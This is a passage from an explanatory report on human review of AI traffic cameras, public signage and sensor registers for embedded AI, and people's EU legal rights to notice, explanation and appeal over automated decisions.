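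She was impressed by the design at first. The developers had sent a privacy assessment to the data protection authority before they collected any drivers' images. They had trained the software on photos taken in different weather, and tested it on people in face masks when the pandemic began. They had also agreed with prosecutors on what counts as an offence, and put the criteria, including how many sections of a finger should be visible, into a manual inside the software. Two officers had to approve each case, and fined drivers were supposed to be able to see their photo online.

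Almost every officer she observed used some version of the motto "when in doubt, throw it out", but they began to doubt at different points. Some were very strict, while others approved photos in which the "phone" could just as well have been a pen. In one session, an experienced officer she calls Jarno wanted to confirm a hit because of the driver's posture and gaze, although the phone was hard to see. Johan, who was new to the system, objected that not even a whole finger was visible, and they deleted the photo.

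Part of the variation came from training, as only one officer per team had received formal instruction, and that officer was expected to pass it on to the rest. Some officers used MONOcam almost daily in spring and summer, while others used it a few days a month.

An officer called William gave the clearest example of over-reliance, or trusting a system's output without checking it. While rejecting a false alarm, he happened to notice that the software had misread a 1 on a number plate as a 2. He said that he usually checked all the plates before closing the software, then realised he hadn't checked any of the others. They turned out to be correct, and he said, "That really makes you lazy."

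Officers checked the supposed phones carefully because they often saw false alarms. They rarely saw misread plates, so it was easy to stop checking for them. If the same happened with phones, a more accurate detector would produce fewer false alarms, but reviewers would be more likely to miss those that remained.

The promised website did not open until 28 March 2023, more than a year and a half after the national roll-out. Before then, only the two officers linked to a fine could open the photo, so a driver's chance of seeing the evidence depended on which officers had handled the fine. Menno emailed one driver's photo to a police station in another province, where a colleague showed it to the driver, who then accepted the fine. Jarno described photos over the phone and otherwise told people to file an objection, though he thought this was a bad way to treat them.

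Officers also used the photos for other purposes. One looked up a driver who had raised both middle fingers and fined him because the car was uninsured. Others shared pictures of colleagues and acquaintances for fun. After Donatz-Fest presented her findings, the police limited the display of non-offenders' photos to three seconds, added a warning against misuse, and started looking into more training.

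There is still a good practical case for the camera. On a day when Donatz-Fest observed both methods, one officer with MONOcam caught 14 offenders, while 22 officers without it caught 29, so the officer with the camera caught more than ten times as many as the average officer without it.

### An ice pack and an empty hand

In November 2023, Tim Hanssen received a fine of €380, plus €9 in costs, for holding a phone while driving the month before. He said he had only been scratching his head, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*. In the photo, which he looked up at the collection agency, he seems at first glance to be on the phone, but a closer look shows that his hand is empty, according to a report in the same database.

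News coverage mostly blamed the AI, but under the police procedure two officers should also have approved the photo. The database lists ten reports on the case and doesn't record whether he got the fine cancelled. His phone records could have shown that he wasn't making a call, but not that he wasn't holding the phone. The photo was his best evidence, and by then he could see it online.

In 2025, a woman called Floortje found a fine of about $500, in her boyfriend's name, for using a phone while she was driving his car. PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) reports that she had been holding an ice pack to her face after having a wisdom tooth removed. According to PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver*, she says the photo also shows her phone in its holder.

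A mistaken fine in Queensland, Australia, is harder to excuse as a difficult judgement. A driver named Anthony was fined A$1,161 for having a phone on his lap, but the two photos on the notice showed it in a windscreen mount, according to CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong*. The photos made the fine easy for Anthony to dispute, and the person who approved it had access to them too. The state withdrew the fine after the case attracted publicity.

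### What each stage removes in Queensland

Three cases are too few to show how often reviewers fail, but Queensland's figures give a better idea of how much they reject. *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (Queensland Audit Office, 2025) examined the state's cameras that detect phones and unfastened seatbelts. Software filters the images, the supplier's staff check those that remain, and two people at the state revenue office then decide whether to issue a fine. The percentages below are calculated from the audit's rounded figures for 2024.

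| Stage | Cases in | Cases passed on | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Supplier's reviewers | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 94.9% |
| Revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 (fines) | 16.8% |

These figures are for assessments rather than cars, because the software can check one photo for both a phone and a seatbelt. The number of fines includes those the state later withdrew, which the audit doesn't list separately.

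About 96% of the cases the software flagged never became a fine. The state deliberately sends many doubtful images for review while the supplier improves the system's accuracy, so this figure doesn't show that the software is useless. Without the people who check the images, the flagged cases would have led to more than 20 times as many fines.

The revenue office's 16.8% rejection rate is harder to interpret, because nobody can tell from a rejection rate how many errors remain. Its staff may be catching what the supplier's reviewers missed, or they may be letting too much through. If 27,400 of the 137,000 cases were not offences, reviewers who correctly rejected 23,000 would still have approved 4,400 wrong fines.

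The transport department audits the software every week by checking that its results agree with human assessments. This is a sensible test of the software, but it relies on the reviewers being right, so an image like Anthony's, which both the software and the reviewers got wrong, would count as agreement. The auditor found that the department had useful controls, including human review, but had not yet done a full ethical risk assessment and needed to find out how well those controls worked.

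### Fines that passed two reviewers

Western Australia has published figures on appeals against its camera fines. It sent drivers warnings for eight months before it began issuing fines on 8 October 2025, according to the WA Government's *Live now. Fines and demerit points apply*. In the next six months it issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines. Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports that drivers appealed against 3,381 of them, about 6%, and that the state withdrew about 2,050, roughly 60% of those appealed.

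At least two independent people check each flagged image before the state decides on a fine, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*. Nearly all of the withdrawn fines should therefore have passed these checks.

Reece Whitby, the road safety minister, said the system worked and that the vast majority of fines were accurate, since the state had withdrawn fewer than 4%. That figure leaves out any wrong fines that drivers paid without appealing, as with Dutch parking fines. The 60% can't be applied to all fines either, because people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. The state also withdrew some fines out of leniency. Whitby said it had waived fines for people who got several in quick succession before they knew about the cameras, according to CarExpert's *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras*.

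Many of the withdrawn fines involved passengers, including children and people with disabilities, according to *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026). A photo can show that a child's belt is in the wrong place, but not that the child pulled it there a moment earlier, or whether the driver could have noticed. Having a third person check the same photo wouldn't help much. The driver would need a chance to explain what happened before the state decides, or at least before the fine is due.

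Checking the images can't catch errors that arise elsewhere in the process. Queensland wrongly gave 1,842 people double demerit points for seatbelt offences between 2021 and 2023, and 121 drivers had their licences suspended as a result, according to Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*. The reviewers had to decide whether an offence had occurred, and they could have been right every time without noticing that the penalty was wrong. In Canberra, about 13,000 seatbelt fines came into doubt because the authorities had certified the cameras for phones but never updated the legal document to cover seatbelts, WhichCar reports.

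### When a human check is more than a formality

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they often fail. In Green's view, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to the algorithm or correct it in the wrong places. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to the staff who operate them. Green wants agencies to show evidence that people can oversee a particular system before the agencies are allowed to use it.

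Queensland's figures count against the broadest version of the first objection, because reviewers who reject 95% of what the software sends them are not deferring to it. MONOcam officers also threw out doubtful images. But much of the research behind Green's argument concerns predictions that nobody can check by looking, such as the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Camera reviewers have an easier task than a judge with a risk score because they can often see whether a driver's hand is empty.

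William's unchecked plates and the Western Australian fines that two people had approved fit Green's argument much better. Together, the cases suggest that reviewers catch errors that are common and visible in the image, and do worse when errors are rare or the missing fact is outside the image. The second objection also has some support. The promise that two people check every image reassures the public, but it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

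The time reviewers have for each image affects both the quality of their decisions and the cost of staffing. At five seconds each, Queensland's 2.7 million flagged cases would take 3,750 hours, about two people's work for a year. At 30 seconds each, they would take 22,500 hours, or about 13 people's work. Five seconds may be plenty to judge an empty hand on a steering wheel, but not one beside an ear. An operator could set a short average time and still let reviewers spend a minute on a hard case, provided it doesn't judge them by how many cases they finish.

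Reviewers could also look at more evidence. MONOcam takes eight photos a second. If an officer was unsure about Hanssen's hand, the photos taken just before and after might have helped, provided the software had kept them and they were clear enough.

Reviewers also need to be free to reject an image. The MONOcam officers had that authority, and the software made rejection the easier choice. Deleting a photo took one click, while passing a confirmed hit to a colleague took at least seven. The first reviewers in Queensland could feel pressure to accept images, because they work for the company that manages the software and every image they reject is a false alarm by their employer's product. The audit doesn't suggest that this influences them, but it is a good reason to have the revenue office check their work.

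A second reviewer adds less protection if they know what the first one decided. Suppose each reviewer wrongly sees a phone in one in ten harmless images. Both will make that mistake on only one in 100 if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if the second always trusts the first. Even when neither knows the other's answer, the true figure is probably somewhere in between, because an ice pack that looks like a phone to one officer may well look like one to the next. MONOcam's second officer always knows the first answer, because they receive only images that a colleague has already confirmed.

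An operator could measure this at little cost by mixing in test images it already knows the answers to, such as staged photos of drivers holding pens, ice packs or nothing. If reviewers approved ten out of 250 harmless test images, the operator would know that they wrongly approve about 4% of images like these, and could see which objects confused them. The tests would also give reviewers a steady supply of errors to find, which William thought kept him paying attention.

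## Signs, indicator lights and public registers

A driver caught by a phone-detection camera gets a letter, but most embedded AI never results in a letter. People find out about it, if at all, from a light on the device, a sign nearby or a public register. All three work only if people notice them or know where to look.

### A light beside the lens

In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested how often people notice the small light that comes on when a laptop's camera is recording. They told 98 participants that the study was about how people perform computer tasks. Each participant read a passage, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk. At a random moment, the camera recorded for ten seconds and a blue light came on beside the lens. This happened again later, while participants filled in a paper test in front of the laptop.

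The researchers first asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened. For the computer task, 28% mentioned the light or the camera, and for the paper task nobody did. When participants chose from a list of possible events, 45% said they had noticed the light during the computer task and 5% during the paper task. People may tick things they never saw, but the recordings support these higher figures, since 49% of participants looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper task.

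Some people noticed the light without understanding it. Of the 44 who reported the light during the computer task, 20 didn't say the camera had recorded them, though some may not have realised they could tick both answers.

In a second experiment with 81 people, about half also saw a translucent red camera symbol that filled the screen, blinked three times, and then shrank into a corner, where it kept blinking. Of these people, 93% noticed the symbol during the computer task and 59% during the paper task. Of those who had only the light, 41% and 5% noticed it. When asked about the computer task, 25% of the people shown the symbol said that the camera had recorded them, compared with 38% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of those shown the symbol had seen only red arrows or blocks. People noticed the symbol much more often than the light, but there is no sign that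 they understood it better.

These percentages can't be applied directly to a street. The participants sat within reach of the lens, and the light came on while they were there. A traffic camera may hang five metres up and run all day, so there is no change to attract attention. The red symbol also needs a screen in front of the person, which embedded AI usually lacks. But participants had only ten seconds to notice each light, while a commuter may pass the same pole hundreds of times a year.

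The gap between the two tasks is more relevant to a street. A signal that reaches nearly half the people facing a device can almost completely fail to reach someone beside it who is busy with something else, as most passers-by are. (Everyone did the paper task second, so the order may have played a part, although the researchers found no evidence that it did.)

A light can also give false reassurance. Portnoff and colleagues cite an attack that recorded video on older Mac laptops without turning on the light. A shutter is more reliable, because a camera can't film through it. *Amsterdam introduces mandatory register for sensors* (Wray, 2021) describes three street cameras with shutters that Amsterdam's Responsible Sensing Lab was then piloting. The first camera's shutter opened and closed on a schedule. Residents could temporarily turn off the second camera, which gave them an override as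 well as notice. Someone had to wind the third by hand every week, to make city staff think about whether they still needed it.

### What a DTPR sign states

Digital Trust for Places and Routines (DTPR) is an open standard of icons, signs and linked web pages that describe technology in public places. Google's Sidewalk Labs started it in 2019 for a planned high-tech district in Toronto, which the company abandoned a year later. The start-up Helpful Places now maintains the standard and sells software and advice to organisations that use it, according to *Can signage build trust in how cities use technology and data?* (Wray, 2023).

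A sign should state what the technology is for, who is responsible for it and whether it collects data that could identify people, and should offer a way to respond. Helpful Places' *Signage* assigns each of these a hexagon. The hexagon for the type of technology is yellow if the system collects identifying data, blue if it collects such data but keeps nothing that identifies anyone, and white if it collects none. A QR code and a short web address lead to a page with more detail, including how the operator processes and stores the data and who can access it. In the first pilots, people could answer a few questions there with emojis, fill in a longer survey or send an email.

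In an early test of signs explaining sensors, 12 Toronto residents had trouble with the abstract icons and relied on the text, according to Code for Canada's *How User Feedback Improved Sidewalk Labs' Signage System* (2019). Most rarely used QR codes, and some thought the linked page would show live readings from the sensors. Participants most wanted to know the technology's purpose, how it benefited residents and whether the data identified anyone.

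The colours show how a system treats data, not what it can do to a person. At Sydney Olympic Park, a system that analyses the mood of crowds got a blue hexagon, a colour Helpful Places describes as calming, because it kept no personal information. The hexagon would still be blue if staff used the results to decide when to close a gate. A simple motion sensor that switches off the lights while someone is reading wouldn't need a technology hexagon, because it doesn't identify anyone.

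### Passers-by in Washington

The most detailed evidence on these signs comes from Washington, DC, where the transport department was testing three systems for making junctions safer. Two analysed footage from existing traffic cameras, and the third monitored speeding with its own cameras that read number plates. *Deploying Digital Trust for Places and Routines (DTPR) in DC* (Farra and Lu, 2023) reports on the 16 signs that explained the systems. Farra and Lu both worked for Helpful Places, so they were evaluating their own company's product.

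Observers watched 672 people pass a sign at three places:

| Place | People | Passed without noticing | Noticed but didn't stop | Stopped to look | Opened the web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida and Georgia Avenues | 196 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Open Streets event, 12th Street | 120 | 63% | 18% | 13% | 6% |
| 1st and L Streets | 356 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

At the two ordinary street corners, about 89% of people walked past without noticing the sign, and almost nobody opened the page. Results were better at the street event, but visitors there were strolling and could ask staff questions at a booth.

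Farra and Lu consider the observations too few to be conclusive. They date from August and September 2022, before workers began putting up the permanent signs on 28 October, so they probably describe reactions to a sign that staff had brought along. Observers also can't always tell whether someone has glanced at a sign. Still, the low figures fit Portnoff's finding that people who are busy with something else miss a small signal.

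Staff also surveyed 32 people, some of them queuing near a beer garden. People generally understood from the sign that the department was trying something new to improve safety, and the web page answered most of their remaining questions. After seeing both, 75% supported the technologies. Several wanted larger text. The survey provides evidence about whether people can understand the sign when asked to read it, but not about whether they would read it on their own.

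More than 700 people visited the web pages in the 80 days up to 15 January 2023, or about nine a day. The number of people who passed the signs is unknown, but if it was 5,000 a day, fewer than one in 500 visited a page. About a fifth of visitors clicked for more detail, and just over a tenth answered the emoji questions. Of those who answered, 58%, or roughly 40 people, said the technology made them happy or very happy.

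Farra and Lu argue that visitor numbers are a poor measure, because the sign alone may tell some people enough. That is plausible for someone who only wants to know whether a camera can recognise their face. But the report's claim that the system answered most residents' questions applies only to people who read it.

### What happened to the feedback

Washington was one of four places in the first group of pilots, along with Boston, the Canadian town of Innisfil, and Angers in France. Wray reported in 2023 that the four had put up 48 signs for 13 technologies, and that almost 1,400 people had used the QR codes. The signs in Angers were all in one square and covered public Wi-Fi, cameras, parking sensors, smart bins and street lighting.

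Nobody in Washington sent an email to the address on the web pages, and too few people filled in the longer survey to give meaningful results. The changes Farra and Lu describe were to the signs rather than the cameras. For example, the department's staff wanted an icon for video too coarse to identify anyone, so the standard now includes one.

Innisfil put four signs on underground waste bins that use sensors to measure how full they are. About 78 people interacted with the signs, and a town official said almost all residents were very happy with the technology. The pilot had more effect on purchasing rules, which the town began revising so that suppliers would have to explain how they handle data before it buys from them.

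Feedback had a more direct result in Boston. Residents said they wanted access to the data and an explanation of how the sensors related to their lives and neighbourhoods, according to the City of Boston's *Digital Trust for Places and Routines*. The city then created public dashboards for its air quality readings. It also replaced its first stickers, which hadn't held up well in the winter, with sturdier signs.

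The systems in these pilots measured air, waste or traffic, and nobody who used the link had just been refused something or fined. So the pilots can't show whether a feedback page would help someone with a complaint about a decision. An operator can see from an unhappy emoji that somebody dislikes a system, but the emoji doesn't oblige anyone to investigate or reply.

Feedback could have more influence before a city has bought anything, because objectors don't have to persuade the city to remove equipment it has already paid for. Farra and Lu recommend putting up signs in advance, and Calgary is now trying this. From early 2026, it planned to place signs in areas where it was only considering new technology, according to the City of Calgary's *Digital Trust for Places & Routines (DTPR) Pilot*.

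The standard has spread slowly. Michigan Central's *An emerging global standard* lists 13 organisations that have used it. Superbloom's *Growing the DTPR ecosystem* reports that Helpful Places and a partner, with support from the US National Science Foundation, are studying what keeps others from adopting it.

### Amsterdam's sensor register

A public register lets people look up a sensor without standing in front of it. Since 1 December 2021, organisations that place sensors along Amsterdam's streets, on vehicles or boats, or in buildings open to the public have had to report them to the city at least five days in advance. They must state what data each sensor collects and report any changes or its removal. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening meldingsplicht sensoren* (2021) defines a sensor as an artificial sense that can make observations and process them digitally. This definition could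 include a motion sensor that controls the lights in a public library.

Operators have to report their sensors but don't need the city's permission. Private individuals are exempt, so video doorbells at people's homes aren't covered. Sensors that the authorities use for public order or criminal investigations are also exempt. A city spokesperson said that revealing their location could interfere with their purpose. The online map shows the type of sensor, its owner and whether it processes personal data. An explanatory note to the rule says that people can use this information to contact the owner or complain to the data protection authority.

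At first the map listed only the city's own sensors. Few others had appeared by late June 2022, although the deadline for registering existing sensors was 1 June, according to Wray (2022), in *Cities pilot icons to raise awareness of sensors*. A spokesperson said that the pandemic had limited registrations and that some businesses expected difficulties if every city had its own register. The city planned a publicity campaign. It can remove an unreported sensor at the owner's expense if warnings have no effect.

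*Het toezicht van de toekomst* (sanderflight.nl, 2024) describes a count of cameras on two kilometres of streets in the east of the city. The count found 30 cameras, excluding doorbells, up from ten in 2014. Of these, 24 were on the façades of private businesses and institutions, such as cafés, a jeweller and a library, and the people counting had to work out the owner and purpose from the building. The city's own camera poles had stickers with a number that led them to the register, where they learned, for instance, that one camera was there to keep out heavy lorries.

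The public-order cameras at Muiderpoort station were missing from the register, as the exemption allows, but another city website listed them and linked to the decision that authorised them. The count doesn't show how many of the 24 private cameras were registered, so it doesn't establish whether coverage had improved since 2022. It does show that stickers are useful, because someone who sees a camera without one can look it up only if they already know the register exists.

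Entries can also be wrong. The documentation for the register's software, City of Amsterdam's *iot api*, says that the reporting form doesn't immediately warn people about incorrect data, and that they can't edit their own sensors' entries. If a shop changed hands and nobody updated its entry, a complaint could go to the previous owner.

Janssen, Verboeket and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Gemeentelijke grip op private sensorgegevens*, a legal study for the city, that a register only slightly improves how well people's rights are protected. Its effect depends on enforcement, upkeep and people's willingness to act on what they find. Asking a company what data it holds about you takes time and knowledge, and one reply rarely reveals how the company actually handles data. Janssen and colleagues suggest that the city consider funding organisations that coordinate many such requests and compare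 the answers. Comparing 200 replies from a company that owns a Wi-Fi tracker in a shopping street, for example, might show that the company keeps data longer than it claims.

The Netherlands also has a register for algorithms, called the Algorithm Register. Its entry *MM Wave sensing pilot*, last changed in September 2025, describes an Amsterdam sensor that estimates how many people are in front of it. The entry gives an email address for questions, but the field for an impact assessment is empty. A resident could use the entry to ask about the project, but not to check whether the sensor had counted them correctly on a given day.

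### Notice is not consent

Critics of the DTPR icons have pointed out that telling people about a system doesn't amount to getting their consent. Consent requires a realistic way to refuse. Someone who reads a sign at a junction in Washington could take another street, if the camera hasn't already filmed them, but someone who lives on the corner can't avoid the camera every day.

Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who advised on the Sidewalk Labs project, also worries that signs could normalise surveillance. If every bin sensor and traffic counter has a similar hexagon, people may accept that cities are full of such devices and overlook the ones that matter most. He would like signs for the most sensitive uses, such as face recognition, to be red. Where a system affects people's rights, he wants the sign itself to name the operator, the legal authority for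 collecting the data and a direct contact, ideally a phone number. He once offered 100 Canadian dollars to anyone who could show him a camera run by a business that met Canada's minimum privacy guidelines, including those on signs, and nobody had won the money by 2023.

Jacqueline Lu of Helpful Places replies that the technology is already widespread and that signs create opportunities for dialogue that otherwise wouldn't exist. She has a point, since people can't object to a system they don't know about. The tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers could fight their landlord's face recognition plan because they had heard about it in advance. But Lu's argument is for having signs, and Clement mostly wants better ones. Signs with a red hexagon and a phone number would serve both their purposes.

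Signs can also mislead people if only some of a city's cameras have them, because people may assume that a street without signs has no cameras. When they learn otherwise, they may see the signs as what Wray calls "ethics theatre". Clement would start with systems that affect people's rights, which would also limit the number of signs.

Operators have their own reasons for putting up signs. Stephanie Dock, who managed the Washington project for the transport department, said they could help "tell our story of the good things that we are doing". Operators can reasonably tell people that a traffic camera can't recognise them. But measuring a sign's success by how happy people feel about the technology favours reassurance, because a clear sign about a harmful system ought to make people unhappy.

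### Announcing a device or a decision

A sign on a pole tells everyone the same thing, while a decision affects a particular person at a particular moment. The sign in Sainsbury's told Warren Rajah that the shop used face recognition, but not why staff had picked him out. The two kinds of notice would look quite different in most of the places where embedded AI operates:

| Place | Notice of a device | Notice of a decision |
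|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | Sign at the entrance | Written note when staff remove someone |
| Parking street | Marking on the scan car | Letter with the photos |
| Office | Register entry for the presence sensor | Panel that warns when the heating will go down |

A camera that only counts pedestrians needs just the first kind, because it makes no decisions about them. The city might then let the camera control the crossing, so that the lights change when it detects someone waiting. If it fails to detect a man in a wheelchair, he could wait through two cycles. He could learn from a sign on the pole that a camera controls the lights and whom to call. A small lamp that comes on when the camera detects somebody would be more useful, because he would see that it was off and could press a button instead. Unlike the light on a laptop, this lamp would show what the system had inferred about him.

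The operator of a street camera, like a shop, usually has no address for the people affected by its decisions, so it has to notify them while they are still there.

### A charging station that explained itself

One project in Amsterdam designed this kind of notice for electric cars. Many cars charging at once can overload the local grid, so at the time 452 of the city's roughly 2,500 charging stations slowed charging at busy hours and sped it up when solar power was available. *Tensions in transparent urban AI* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped design a screen to explain these changes and then tested it with drivers.

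The prototype was a full-size cardboard charging station with a tablet on top. The screen listed the rules that affected charging speed, including priority for shared cars, and showed how much each rule raised or lowered the speed. At the end, it displayed a receipt with the amount charged, any changes while the driver was away, and a QR code for a digital copy. The researchers recruited nine drivers at a fast-charging site and asked them to use the prototype as if they were charging their cars.

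According to the researchers' reading of project documents, the experts behind the project expected truthful information to help drivers judge whether the system was fair. They also hoped it would make the public accept smart charging. They wanted the screen to have a positive tone, with "no algorithmic doom scenarios".

Most of the drivers didn't mind that software was setting the charging speed, and several found the explanations a burden. "I just want to charge," one said. Another mainly wanted to know how full the battery was and how long it would take to reach 100%, and a third would have preferred to read about the system afterwards. Some said they might charge at a different time to get a higher speed, though others said they would probably change nothing.

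Many of the nine drivers, however, objected to the priority for shared cars, which none of them drove, although some accepted the environmental reason for it. One driver linked the rule to the city's politics and feared that politicians would take it further. The explanation let people see a policy they disagreed with, which made acceptance less likely, at least for that rule.

Several drivers thought the list of rules was a menu and tried to work out what to choose. When they learned that they couldn't change anything, some wondered what the list was for. One asked, "why should I have all that information?" If they disagreed with a decision, most would simply look for another charging station, and one would complain on Twitter.

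Nine drivers, most of them highly educated, are too few to show how common these reactions are. They were also using a cardboard model, and the test took place at a site where people expect to charge quickly. A slow session on a city street might have bothered them less. Alfrink later attributed the problems partly to information that came at the wrong time and in the wrong form, and partly to the drivers' lack of control.

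To address both problems, the main screen could show the time left and let anyone tap to see the rules, and the receipt could include a link for objecting to a rule. Someone at the city would have to read the objections and be able to change the priority for shared cars. The link would also need a clear label, because none of the nine drivers suggested using the receipt to dispute a decision.

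## Legal rights to be told, to get an explanation and to appeal

The drivers at Amsterdam's cardboard charging station could read an explanation because a project team had designed one. A legal right to an explanation doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill, but it applies only under certain conditions, which embedded AI often doesn't meet. Some rights cover any use of personal data, while others apply only when a decision is fully automated or when the law classes a system as high-risk.

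### Rights that come with any personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about anyone an operator could identify, including face templates and number plates. Under Article 13, an operator that collects this data directly from people must tell them at the time who it is, why it wants the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights they have.

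This duty applies to cameras too. In a case about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in December 2025 that passengers must get the information immediately. The court accepted that a sign could give the most important points if people could easily find the rest elsewhere.

Under Article 14, an operator that gets a person's data from someone else, as when one shop passes a photo to another, normally has up to a month to tell that person. It doesn't have to if telling them would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. A retailer with a photo of a suspected thief but no name or address would probably rely on this exception.

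People can also ask what data an operator holds about them and where it came from, have false data corrected, and object to some uses. These rights apply even if no serious decision was made and no algorithm was used. UK law contains them too, so when staff ordered Ian Clayton out of a shop in Chester, he could ask who had supplied the false watchlist entry. If an operator doesn't comply, people can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

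### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives stronger protection against some automated decisions. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), this protection applies only if the decision is based solely on automated processing, involves personal data, and has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

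An operator may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. If the decision uses biometric data to identify someone, the operator needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

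A fine has a legal effect because the person now owes money. The term "similarly significant" is vaguer. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, it depends on whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, has a lasting effect, or excludes them from something. Under the same guidance, a decision with little effect on most people can be significant for someone vulnerable.

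The Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's software calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and a bank turned down an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Without this ruling, neither company might have had to explain the result, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

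Many decisions made partly by software and partly by people still fall outside Article 22. AlgoSoc gives the example of public bodies that use software to pick out suspected fraudsters for officials to investigate.

In February 2025 the court ruled on a decision that Article 22 does cover. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far the outcome would have changed with different personal data could help.

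If Article 22 covered the apartment lock that refused Grace, her landlord could tell her that her face had scored 58 against a threshold of 65, and that better light would probably have raised the score enough. Sending her the matching algorithm wouldn't satisfy this duty. A company that considers some of the information, such as the threshold, a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

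### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on notice and explanation. It calls the operator of a system the "deployer" and the company that develops it the "provider". In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules.

| AI Act rule | Position in December 2026 |
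|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting directly with AI (Article 50(1)) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (Article 50(3)) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Right to complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Tell workers about a high-risk system before using it (Article 26(7)) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |
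| Tell people that a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them (Article 26(11)) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Explain certain decisions on request (Article 86) | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but probably unusable until 2 December 2027 |

The rules that already apply do little for people affected by embedded AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain that Article 50(1) is mainly about chatbots, voice assistants and robots. They exclude face-recognition access controls because these only collect data passively and can't engage in an exchange. This is debatable, since the Commission also counts physical actions as interaction, and a door that opens for some faces does respond to them. The guidelines treat AI in home appliances as obvious if it only helps run the appliance.

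According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, Article 50(3) requires operators to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, whether the analysis happens live or later. A camera that infers shoppers' moods could therefore require a notice under this rule, but one that compares their faces with a watchlist wouldn't, because it identifies people instead of categorising them.

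The postponed duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include software that monitors and evaluates workers and, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, remote biometric identification. An employer who used the office's presence log to judge attendance would probably be running a high-risk system. Using the log only to control the lights wouldn't make the system high-risk.

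From December 2027, operators of listed systems must tell people about them even when the software only assists with a decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Operators must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers only decisions that are based on a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

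The starting date of the right to an explanation under the EU AI Act is unclear in practice. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't change that date. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Someone seeking an explanation before then could argue that Annex III already identifies the systems, but the operator would have a strong reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

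Many existing systems may be exempt from these duties for much longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline, later units of the same model are also exempt until the design changes significantly. A supplier that first sells a face recognition system to a shop in November 2027, for example, could still sell identical systems in 2031. The AI Act would apparently not require the shops that bought them to tell customers about them, though the GDPR would still apply. For systems intended for public authorities, both providers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

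The legislators' main reason for the delay was that the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. Companies can fairly object to rules they don't yet know how to follow, but the delay also makes people wait for explanations.

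### Four decisions under EU law

The table shows how the law as of December 2026 applies to four decisions, assuming that all four are made in the EU and that the parking fine is Dutch.

| Decision | Notice | Reason | Human review | Appeal | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blind lowers in an office | Only if the system uses personal data | No | No | No specific right; workers can complain to the employer | Whether workplace rules on glare require an override |
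| An apartment door stays shut | Yes, about the camera and face data | Only if Article 22 applies | Only if Article 22 applies | Data protection authority or court | Whether the refusal is significant enough |
| A shop alert leads to removal | Yes, about the camera; exceptions may cover the watchlist entry | Access to the data and their source; more if Article 22 applies | Only if Article 22 applies | Data protection authority or court | Whether staff or software decided, and whether the system is lawful |
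| A camera leads to a parking fine | Yes, about the filming and the fine | Yes, for the fine | Yes, after an objection | Yes, an objection and then a court | Whether a quick check before the fine counts as human involvement |

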